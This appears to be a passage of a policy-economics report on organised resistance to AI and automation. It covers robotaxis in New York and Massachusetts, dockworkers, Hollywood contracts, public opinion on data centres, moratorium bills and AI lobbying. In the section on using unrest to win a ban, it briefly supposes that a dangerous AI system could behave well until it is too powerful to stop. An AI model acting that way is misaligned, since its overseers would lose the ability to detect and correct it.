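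If that were right, a driverless car could be much safer than the average driver and still crash more often than a professional. Suppose average drivers have 14 serious crashes over some distance and professionals have one. A driverless car with 90% fewer than average would have 1.4, which is 40% more than the professionals. The report estimated that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet.

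The researchers retracted this analysis within days because of discrepancies in the city's crash records. According to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026), their revised version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The retracted version had estimated Waymo's rate of these most serious crashes at 1.5 times the for-hire rate.

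The revised figures are good evidence in Waymo's favour, but they don't show how it would perform in New York. Waymo had tested only eight cars there, all with specialists on board, so nearly all of its driverless record comes from other cities. In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans calls the record encouraging and asks for more miles in more conditions. It also argues that driverless taxis would add to congestion, partly because scarce parking would keep them driving empty. Congestion would be a reason to limit them even if they were safe and cost no jobs.

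The correction didn't end the opposition. In September Bhairavi Desai, who leads the Taxi Workers Alliance, called driverless cars a threat "to the idea of this job at all", an objection that doesn't depend on how often the cars crash. The Transport Workers Union objects mainly on safety grounds, citing cars that blocked emergency crews and stopped working during a power cut in San Francisco. A low crash rate doesn't rule out such failures.

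### What the drivers are defending

More than 80,000 people without medallions drive for apps in New York in a given month. Their cars aren't very specific assets, because owners can sell them or use them for something else, and driving isn't a rare skill. Most of these drivers stand to lose a licensed job with a minimum rate of pay, in a market where the city has limited the number of cars since 2018. In a 2024 Taxi and Limousine Commission survey cited by Vital City, 80% of for-hire drivers had no other income and 56% had been driving for at least five years.

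A hypothetical driver works 2,000 hours a year, clears $22 an hour after expenses and could earn $17 in the next-best job. Moving to that job would mean losing $10,000 a year, or about $77,000 in present value over ten years at a 5% discount rate. Most of this is economic rent, since a driver's licence costs far less than a professional qualification and the extra pay depends on city rules. It is still a large loss for a household with no other income.

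Waymo offered the governor a $20 million fund for displaced workers if the state legalised its service, according to a New York Times report cited by Vital City. The fund would come to about $111 for each of the 180,000 drivers the commission licenses. Even if only a tenth of them lost their work, each of those drivers would get about $1,100.

Medallion owners are in a different position because they could gain from driverless taxis. A state bill, S.2688/A.793, would reserve driverless taxi licences for existing medallion holders. The Business Council strongly opposes it in *S.2688 Hoylman-Sigal / A.793 Lasher*. The bill was in committee in January 2026, according to LegiList's *A 793*. Vital City favours a similar rule requiring companies to lease or buy a medallion for each car. It says a city council bill by Gale Brewer proposes something like this, but the bill summary in intro.nyc's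 *Licensing and use of autonomous vehicles as taxis* (2026) mentions licensing, safety and insurance, not medallions.

If a driverless taxi earned $25,000 a year after every cost except the medallion, a company would pay up to $25,000 a year to lease a medallion. At a 10% discount rate, that income is worth $250,000, about two and a half times the current price of a medallion. But owners had more than 4,000 medallions in storage at the start of 2024, so many of them would compete to lease to the first few hundred driverless taxis, and leases would be cheap. Lease prices would rise only once companies wanted to run more cars than there were spare medallions.

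Under the rule, fleets and lenders that hold thousands of medallions would collect much of the income, while a yellow cab driver who leases could be replaced by a driverless car. App drivers would get some protection even though they own no medallions, because the city has only about one medallion for every six ride-hailing cars. For drivers without medallions, Vital City suggests a surcharge on driverless rides and first refusal on jobs cleaning and supervising the cars, though it concedes that these jobs won't be as pleasant as driving.

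### Who paid for the lobbying

Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, adds up what the two companies spent on lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026. Most of the spending, $12.7 million, came from Citizens for Affordable Rates, an Uber-backed group campaigning to change car insurance law, which has nothing to do with driverless cars. Uber reported spending $10.3 million, but that includes $9.1 million it gave to this group, so adding the two figures would count that money twice. Waymo spent $1.1 million.

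Uber got most of the insurance changes it wanted, while Waymo got nothing it wanted. Lobbying money could explain the difference, but the two companies also faced different opponents. Unions can offer politicians votes and endorsements, which lobbying totals don't include.

Uber also had an interest in Waymo's failure. Streetsblog called Hochul's reversal welcome news for Uber, which supports one of the driver groups that opposed her plan. Part of the resistance to driverless taxis in New York may therefore come from a competitor whose main asset is a large network of human drivers.

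### Massachusetts

Unions in Massachusetts began their campaign before Waymo had announced a service there. In June 2025 the Teamsters (2025), a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, demanded a law requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle and urged legislators to reject a rival bill that Waymo sponsored. Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars* describes unions rallying against legislation that would have overridden local bans.

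A labour leader said that driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters, according to the Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). The app-driver figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it includes everyone who drives for an app, however few hours they work.

Boston city councillors proposed their own ordinance that July. It would ban driverless services until a committee that included union representatives had studied their effects on traffic and jobs, according to Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025). Even after the study, each car would need a human operator, Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reports. The ordinance would therefore have ruled out driverless service whatever the study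 found, which suggests that the study wasn't meant to decide whether to allow it.

The state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, took the opposite view. At a panel discussion that Agency Checklists (2026) covered, he called driverless cars a "moral imperative" because of Waymo's crash record. He asked whether anyone would withhold an inoculation that kept people out of emergency rooms in order to protect the jobs of emergency room workers. (Paley was an early investor in Uber.)

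In April and May 2026, Paley talked to union leaders about a proposal to let companies like Waymo operate. They said it could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport. Governor Maura Healey then filed an economic development bill without the provision, and neither chamber added it, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026). *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) gives app drivers most of the credit for the outcome.

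Both articles rely on the Boston Globe's reporting. The order of events makes it likely that the unions influenced the decision, and Healey was running for re-election. Mark Fagan, a transport specialist at Harvard, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". But the worry about trucks and buses suggests that app drivers weren't the only workers who influenced the decision, and Healey may also have been following public opinion. MASSterList reported a poll in which three-quarters of the state's voters opposed driverless vehicles, although a union coalition had paid for the poll.

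Massachusetts app drivers had recently gained minimum pay and a union. *Massachusetts Is on Track to Destroy Rideshare* (Curtis, 2026), a critical article, puts their minimum pay at $32.50 an hour plus benefits, which came from a legal settlement with Uber and Lyft. MASSterList reported that the state certified their union, the first of its kind in the country, in May. These gains would be worth little if passengers switched to driverless cars. The union would also lose members, which gives its leaders their own reasons to resist. Drivers' unions were still campaigning in October, when they held a rally in Cambridge, described in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026).

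### Where Waymo already operates

San Francisco's elected supervisors also disliked Waymo, and in 2023 they unanimously refused it a 44-space staff car park after a retired Teamster warned that the site might later serve automated deliveries. The refusal made little difference because, as Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* explains, the state has authority over driverless vehicles in California, and a state commission approved Waymo's commercial service a few months later. Governor Gavin Newsom also twice vetoed Teamsters-backed bills that would have required drivers in large self-driving trucks.

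| Place | Who decides | Organisation of drivers | Costly taxi licences | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Arizona, Georgia, Florida | Mainly the state | Weak | In a few cities | Running |
| California | The state | Strong Teamsters; app drivers gained a legal route to a union only in 2025 | San Francisco | Running |
| New York City | The state and the city | Strong | Yes | None |
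| Massachusetts | The state, with Boston seeking its own rules | Strong Teamsters and an app drivers' union | Boston | None |

Costly licences explain little of this pattern. San Francisco began selling taxi medallions for $250,000 in 2010, and their owners couldn't keep Waymo out. Boston's medallions were once worth even more, but app drivers and Teamsters led the campaign there. It seems to matter more which level of government decides and whether drivers can put pressure on it.

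Timing also matters. Unions are strong in California too, but the state's rules date largely from the 2010s, when few activists paid attention to driverless cars. By the time unions objected, they needed a new law and a governor willing to sign it. In New York and Massachusetts, Waymo needs the new law instead, so delay helps the drivers. Four rows are too few to separate these explanations, especially as the states with weak unions all had Republican governors when they first welcomed the technology.

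Cases in which workers blocked driverless taxis also get far more attention than those in which they didn't. A fight produces hearings, rallies and angry quotations, while a launch in a city without organised drivers may produce one short article. Judging the success of resistance by the number of stories about New York and Boston would therefore greatly overestimate it. Waymo had commercial services in five metropolitan areas in August 2025 and in 11 about a year later.

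The two refusals may not last. Vital City warns that a federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would let companies deploy driverless vehicles despite state and local objections, though the bill had been stalled since February. Supporters of driverless cabs are also organising in New York. Ramsay (2026), in *Early Addition*, reports that Christine Quinn, a former city council speaker, is part of a new nonprofit that argues the cabs would be safer for women.

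### Dockworkers

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts could resist automation by striking, without having to persuade a legislature. In June 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off contract talks over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that checked in trucks without union labour. On 1 October about 45,000 members went on strike and closed ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after three days with a promise of a 61.5% pay rise over six years, and the two sides postponed negotiations over automation.

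Dockworkers' main asset is control of a bottleneck. A factory waiting for parts can't easily bring a container ashore without dockworkers, so a short strike costs other businesses far more than it costs the strikers. Individual dockworkers also have seniority, which gives them first choice of the best-paid work but is worth nothing outside the port. If a senior dockworker earns $150,000 a year and could earn $60,000 elsewhere (both made-up figures), the specificity of that position is 60%, the share of pay the worker would lose by leaving.

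The union and the employers agreed on automation in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had publicly sided with the union. The contract runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated equipment but allows semi-automated cranes and other new technology if the employers guarantee staffing. Some East Coast terminals already used such cranes, so the agreement didn't undo existing automation.

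The two sides had settled the pay rise three months earlier, so it wasn't clearly a payment for accepting machines. But dockworkers have accepted machines in exchange for money before. In 1960 West Coast employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, in return for more freedom to mechanise. East Coast employers have long paid a royalty on cargo in containers, which replaced most of the men who used to load ships by hand. The workers who remained received a share of the gains.

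### Writers and actors

Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. They feared that a studio would use software to produce a first draft and then hire a writer to fix it. If an original script paid $100,000 and a rewrite paid $30,000, the writer would earn $70,000 less, even after replacing the software's entire draft. The writer could also lose the screen credit, which brings payments when a film is shown again and helps a writer get hired.

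Under the contract that ended the strike, text from an AI system doesn't count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. A studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material. It can't require them to use AI, but they may use it if the studio agrees.

Actors struck for 118 days that year. Their most distinctive asset is their likeness, meaning their face, voice and way of moving. A studio now needs an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica. If the actor takes part in making the replica and the studio uses it in the actor's place, the studio generally pays for the days the actor would have worked. For scenes that would have taken five days at $1,200 a day, the actor gets $6,000. The studio may save on sets and travel but not on the actor's pay, so it has less reason to use the replica.

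Actors have weaker protection when AI generates a performer who resembles no real person. The studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but doesn't need any actor's consent. Neither the writers nor the actors won a general payment for the use of their past work to train AI, though the writers reserved the right to argue that such use is unlawful.

Video game performers won similar terms in July 2025, after a strike of nearly 11 months. Their renewed contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, which stops companies from using the replicas to make new material. This protects the performers' ability to bargain over AI in future, because a strike has little force if the employer can carry on without the strikers.

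### Contracts compared with laws

Drivers have delayed the technology in two places, dockworkers have put off full automation until at least 2030, and performers have won control over some uses of AI and payment for others, but none of these groups has stopped the technology everywhere.

| Group | Asset | Restriction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| App drivers | Regulated pay and, in Massachusetts, bargaining rights | No driverless service without a change in the rules | None |
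| Medallion owners in New York | A licence limited in number | The same | None yet, but a medallion requirement would create one |
| Dockworkers | Control of a bottleneck, and seniority | No fully automated equipment | Higher pay, agreed separately |
| Writers | Credits and the pay attached to them | AI text can't reduce credit or pay | Full rates when a studio supplies AI text |
| Actors | Likeness | No digital replica without consent | Pay for a replica's work |

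A contract can be more precise than a law because employers and unions know which tasks matter, and they can revise its terms every few years as AI improves. Workers also have more reason to trust a promise of compensation when it is in a contract, because their union can enforce the payments and strike when the contract ends. But a contract helps only people who already belong to the union, which excludes, for example, a graduate who never gets a first writing job.

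Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. A studio with no agreement with the actors' union can generate a performer without notifying anyone. The dockworkers are in a stronger position than the drivers, because the employers who would buy the cranes signed the contract. The new Massachusetts drivers' union may be able to bargain with Uber and Lyft over driverless cars on their apps. But it has no way to bargain with Waymo, which has no need to employ drivers and can find passengers through its own app, so the drivers still need the state to restrict it.

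## Competing explanations for opposition to AI, and the assets on the other side

Drivers and dockworkers oppose machines that would do their jobs, but they are a small part of the public that wants AI to slow down. In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and about as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control to the same degree. These answers don't show how many people have jobs, skills or assets of their own to protect.

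### Worry about other people's jobs

In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center found almost the same share in June. But only 30% of workers in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Since more than 70% of workers expected fewer job opportunities, at least four in ten workers expected this without being concerned about their own job.

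Some of these workers could still lose income. If displaced translators apply for teaching jobs, teachers' pay may fall even if AI can't teach. Others may be too optimistic about their own jobs, and the share who were worried had risen from 21% a year earlier. But people who object to AI out of concern for strangers or for their children aren't defending an asset of their own.

How often people mention jobs depends heavily on the question. The table compares the Quinnipiac poll with Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The Gallup percentages are from Government Technology.

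| What people had to do | Share citing jobs | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each risk of AI separately (ABC News) | 65% called it a high risk | Hacking 73%, losing the ability to decide without AI 62%, human extinction 33% |
| Name their biggest concern (RealClearPolling) | 21% | Electricity costs 29%, blackouts 24% |
| Describe how AI will change things (Change Research) | About 20%, including worries about concentrated wealth | All less common |
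| Explain why they oppose a local data centre (Government Technology) | 12% | Strain on resources 50%, quality of life 22% |
| Choose reasons for opposing one from a list (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Not on the list | Electricity costs 72%, water 64%, noise 41% |

When people rate each risk separately, they can call all of them high, which makes every worry look common. Asking for their biggest concern hides the others. The open-ended questions are probably the best guide, but some of the 12% to 20% who mentioned jobs were presumably thinking of other people's jobs. The lost value of skills and licences therefore seems to explain only a minority of the public's opposition to AI, although it explains much more of the opposition from organised occupations.

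Customers can also want to keep professionals involved. In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% of respondents said they would want both AI and a human to read their medical scan even if AI had proved more accurate than a human, and only 3% would rely on AI alone. A law requiring a radiologist could therefore be popular with patients who gain nothing from radiologists' pay.

### What data-centre opponents object to

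Data centres have become the main target of local campaigns against AI. In March, 71% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup. Stranded skills are a poor explanation for this, because workers in exposed occupations tend to be better off and Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition by income or education. By contrast, opposition was 78% among people who worried about the environment and 52% among those who didn't.

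Some opponents do have an asset at stake, their home. Government Technology includes property values among the quality-of-life concerns. A homeowner next to a noisy data centre can suffer a loss, but would have the same reason to fight a noisy warehouse.

Still, people judge data centres more harshly than other large buildings. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports polling by the company Public First, which found that Americans favoured building more data centres for online banking and video by 42% to 24%, but narrowly opposed building more to train AI models, by 33% to 31%. ITIF is a think tank that wants more data centres built, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate hostility to AI. Worry about electricity and water can't easily explain the gap, unless people assumed that AI data centres use more of both.

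The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia ran a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data centre. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that regular AI users are less negative about AI but not about data centres. If views of AI fully explained the opposition, regular users should be less negative about data centres too.

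Money also affects support for local data centres. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a poll in which support for a local data centre halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), people who didn't support a local data centre said how large a one-time tax rebate it would take to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% wanted more than $1 million.

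A $10 monthly increase that lasted forever would have a present value of $2,400 at 5%, so the typical non-supporter wanted about four times that. They may have expected a larger increase, also counted noise and water, or named a high price. Paying every resident of a median-sized county $10,000 would cost $240 million, adding 2.4% to the cost of a $10 billion project, and on these answers would bring support to nearly 60%. Many opponents would apparently accept a data centre next door in return for money, though it is easier to say so in a survey than to do it.

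### The moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The House version, which followed in June, would prohibit new data centres and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passes a law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

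*Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the bill applies to AI facilities above 20 megawatts. A law ending the moratorium would have to prevent job losses, share AI's economic benefits, protect household electricity bills and let communities approve or reject projects. The bill therefore appeals to people with very different reasons for opposing AI, and support for it doesn't show which reason matters most.

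The bill would also change who benefits from delay. AI companies can currently build unless a government stops them. Under the clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, construction could resume only after Congress passed a new law expressly ending the moratorium. The companies would then lose if legislators did nothing, as Waymo does in New York.

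A narrower law could split the coalition by satisfying people who object only to their electricity bills but not those who fear AI itself. In February, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make data centres supply their own power. Hawley went further after heavy Republican losses in the November midterms and called for a moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading House Democrats made a similar call days later. Data centres were a major campaign issue, but that doesn't mean they decided the election.

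### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle suggested in 1983 that a rule tends to last when two very different groups want it. Yandle's example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to keep the ban, and the bootleggers had a steady income to spend on defending it.

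A data-centre moratorium could create what Yandle calls "bootleggers", groups that profit from a restriction. Limiting the number of data centres would make existing ones more valuable, much as New York's limit on taxi medallions did for medallions. If an owner collects $100 million a year in rent and has costs of $60 million, a 20% rise in rents from scarcity would increase its profit from $40 million to $60 million. But the largest AI companies want to build far more than they already have, and their trade associations are lobbying for construction. So far, the moratorium has many "Baptists", who support it on moral grounds, but few obvious bootleggers, which on Yandle's theory makes it less likely to last.

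Large AI developers could be more natural bootleggers for safety rules. If every developer had to pay $20 million for safety tests, the cost would be 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million. The large company might therefore welcome the rule, and the tests might still prevent disasters. As with licensing, the details of the rule can help to separate these motives. An incumbent seeking protection from rivals should favour high fixed costs and exemptions for its existing models, while a safety advocate should want the most dangerous systems tested whoever owns them.

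Employees of AI companies have unusually mixed interests. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many presumably own shares or options in their employers. If slower development postponed all of a company's profits by a year, $2 million of an employee's shares would be worth about $180,000 less at a 10% discount rate. That they signed anyway is some evidence that their concern about safety is sincere.

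But the letter was about *automated* AI development, in which AI does the work of AI researchers. AI has so far raised the value of the signers' skills, but automating their work is the kind of progress most likely to destroy that value. A slower pace could protect their careers while lowering the value of their shares. Signing was also a much smaller sacrifice than a moratorium would be, since the signers asked for the ability to slow down and not for an immediate halt. The signatures therefore can't show which motive was stronger.

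### Alliances between labour and AI safety

Unions and AI-safety groups have sometimes supported the same measures. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 unions and safety groups both opposed a federal provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision. These were temporary coalitions on single bills, and the groups could oppose a limit on state laws without agreeing on what those laws should do.

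Labour is also divided, because AI has made some workers' skills more valuable, especially in construction. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal article that called data centres a "gold rush" for construction workers. An electrician who builds data centres and an office clerk whom AI might replace could belong to the same union federation and want opposite things.

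### Using unrest to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, propose a much more ambitious alliance to seek a long-lasting international ban on research into advanced AI, because they think such AI could endanger human survival. Three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, had argued that preventing small AI accidents might make such a ban less likely, because people may not support one until they have seen AI do harm. They suggested allowing accidents to happen and using them to build support for a ban.

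Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is ethical or would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, and a large one might come too late. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

Sterri and Skjelbred would use job losses instead. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a fault, and it would mobilise unions and small businesses that otherwise take little interest in AI safety. Labour movements could then press governments around the world for an enforceable ban. The losses have to be sudden, because if they are gradual, workers move to new jobs or blame themselves, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, it might make sense to speed up automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal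 basic income.

The plan's weakest point is that displaced workers may prefer payment to a ban. In a hypothetical electorate, 60% of voters support a ban, 20% because of safety and 40% because they have lost work. In Jacobs's survey, about three-quarters of workers would have quit in exchange for their full salary. If the same share of displaced voters dropped their support once the government replaced their income, support for the ban would fall to 30%. The drop could be smaller, because some would still want their old work back or distrust the government's promise. But unions have accepted such deals before, as West Coast dockworkers did in 1960.

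Opposing compensation would make this less likely, but it would also put safety advocates in conflict with the unions they need. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that it would be hard to lead a workers' uprising after doing nothing to prevent automation. They suggest that some advocates could speed up automation while others build the coalition, and admit that the plan might defeat itself if it became public.

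Workers might also demand bans that restrict the use of AI but not the training of more powerful models. New York's taxi drivers, for example, want a person in every taxi, and the writers' contract limits how studios use AI text. Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy could therefore produce an outcome they warn about, in which research continues during a ban on deployment and much more capable systems arrive all at once when the ban ends.

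Unrest does not reliably turn into opposition to technology either. In Western Europe, exposure to robots moved votes towards radical-right parties, most of which now favour faster AI adoption. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make international cooperation harder. Mass unemployment could also raise the risk of war and give more skilled people a reason to misuse AI. People who lose their income may also lose political influence, as the handloom weavers did.

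Another objection is that dangerous AI could arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors won't keep paying for better models unless companies can sell the current ones, so widespread automation should come first. That is plausible, but investors may fund development for years in the hope of future profits, and companies can use their best models internally before selling them.

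The ethical defence is also weak. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that people generally let companies replace workers with machines, partly because nearly everyone benefits in the long run. But unlike ordinary automation by companies, this strategy depends on the replaced workers suffering, because those who quickly found good jobs or received generous support would have little reason to revolt.

### AI capital can be stranded too

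AI companies also have assets to defend. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Once they have paid for chips and buildings, a rule that limits what they may train or sell can strand that investment. Banks or video companies can use the data-centre buildings instead, but specialised AI chips have fewer other uses, and their resale price would collapse if a rule covered every likely buyer. A rule in only one country would do less damage, because owners could sell the chips abroad.

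Delay hurts these owners but helps the holder of a threatened licence. Suppose a company buys chips that should earn $2 billion a year for four years before newer ones make them obsolete. At a 10% discount rate, that income is worth about $6.3 billion. The chips become obsolete on the same date even if they sit idle, so if a dispute over a data centre leaves them unused for the first year, the company loses $1.8 billion, or 29% of their value. The National Security Institute says that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of data-centre projects. That figure measures planned investment, and a company that can build elsewhere loses much less than the amount it planned to invest.

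Restrictions on AI can also lower the value of AI companies' shares. A founder whose wealth is mostly in one AI company has as much reason to lobby as a taxi owner with one medallion, and has far more money to spend on lobbying.

In 2025, 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, up from 1,332 in 2022, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. The number who reported lobbying on data centres rose from 68 to 406. Corporations and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring, and unions, universities and campaign groups did the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

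These counts overstate the effort devoted to AI because they include anyone who reported lobbying on it even once. They also include many companies that use AI but don't make it. Public Citizen, which published the analysis, campaigns for stricter regulation. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) also found substantial lobbying, with firms earning almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025. That total includes some lobbying on other issues and excludes companies' own staff. The Star reports that wealthy AI backers, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms by March 2026.

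### The race to regulate

Callander argues that waiting for better evidence about AI gives its makers time to become too powerful to regulate. Governments often can't discover a technology's harms until people use it widely. But wider use makes the industry richer and gives it more employees, customers and suppliers who will defend it.

The lobbying contest from the theory section can illustrate this. Suppose supporters of regulation always spend 100, while the industry's spending starts at 10 and doubles every year. Suppose also that officials have a 20% chance of choosing the right rule now, 50% after three years and 80% after five.

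| When the government acts | Chance of passing a rule | Chance that it is the right rule | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 91% | 20% | 18% |
| After three years | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| After five years | 24% | 80% | 19% |

With these made-up numbers, waiting three years is better than acting at once or waiting five. Callander would rather weaken the link between the industry's growth and its political power. Congress could give an agency authority over AI now and let it write the rules later. If the agency still had a 91% chance of imposing a rule after five years, the chance of getting the right rule would rise to 73%. The industry could capture the agency, however. Callander also suggests separating the parts of the industry that have the most money from those that have the most jobs and public sympathy.

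The first companies to grow may use their influence against rivals as well as regulators. Callander expects them to lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach, which would push newcomers to copy that approach even if another would have been better or safer.

Callander lists four sources of political power: money, the number of votes an industry can deliver, whether those votes are in places that matter electorally, and public sympathy. AI companies have plenty of money but little sympathy. Their growth has also created opponents, because people who never think about AI policy notice a data centre next door. Because of this opposition, which Callander's argument leaves out, regulators don't always get weaker as the industry expands.

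The industry's record in Washington is mixed. It failed to get the ten-year limit on state AI laws through Congress in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy of light regulation. But a president can revoke an executive order at any time, so the companies still need Congress to pass a lasting federal standard. Members of both parties in Congress now want to stop them from building data centres.
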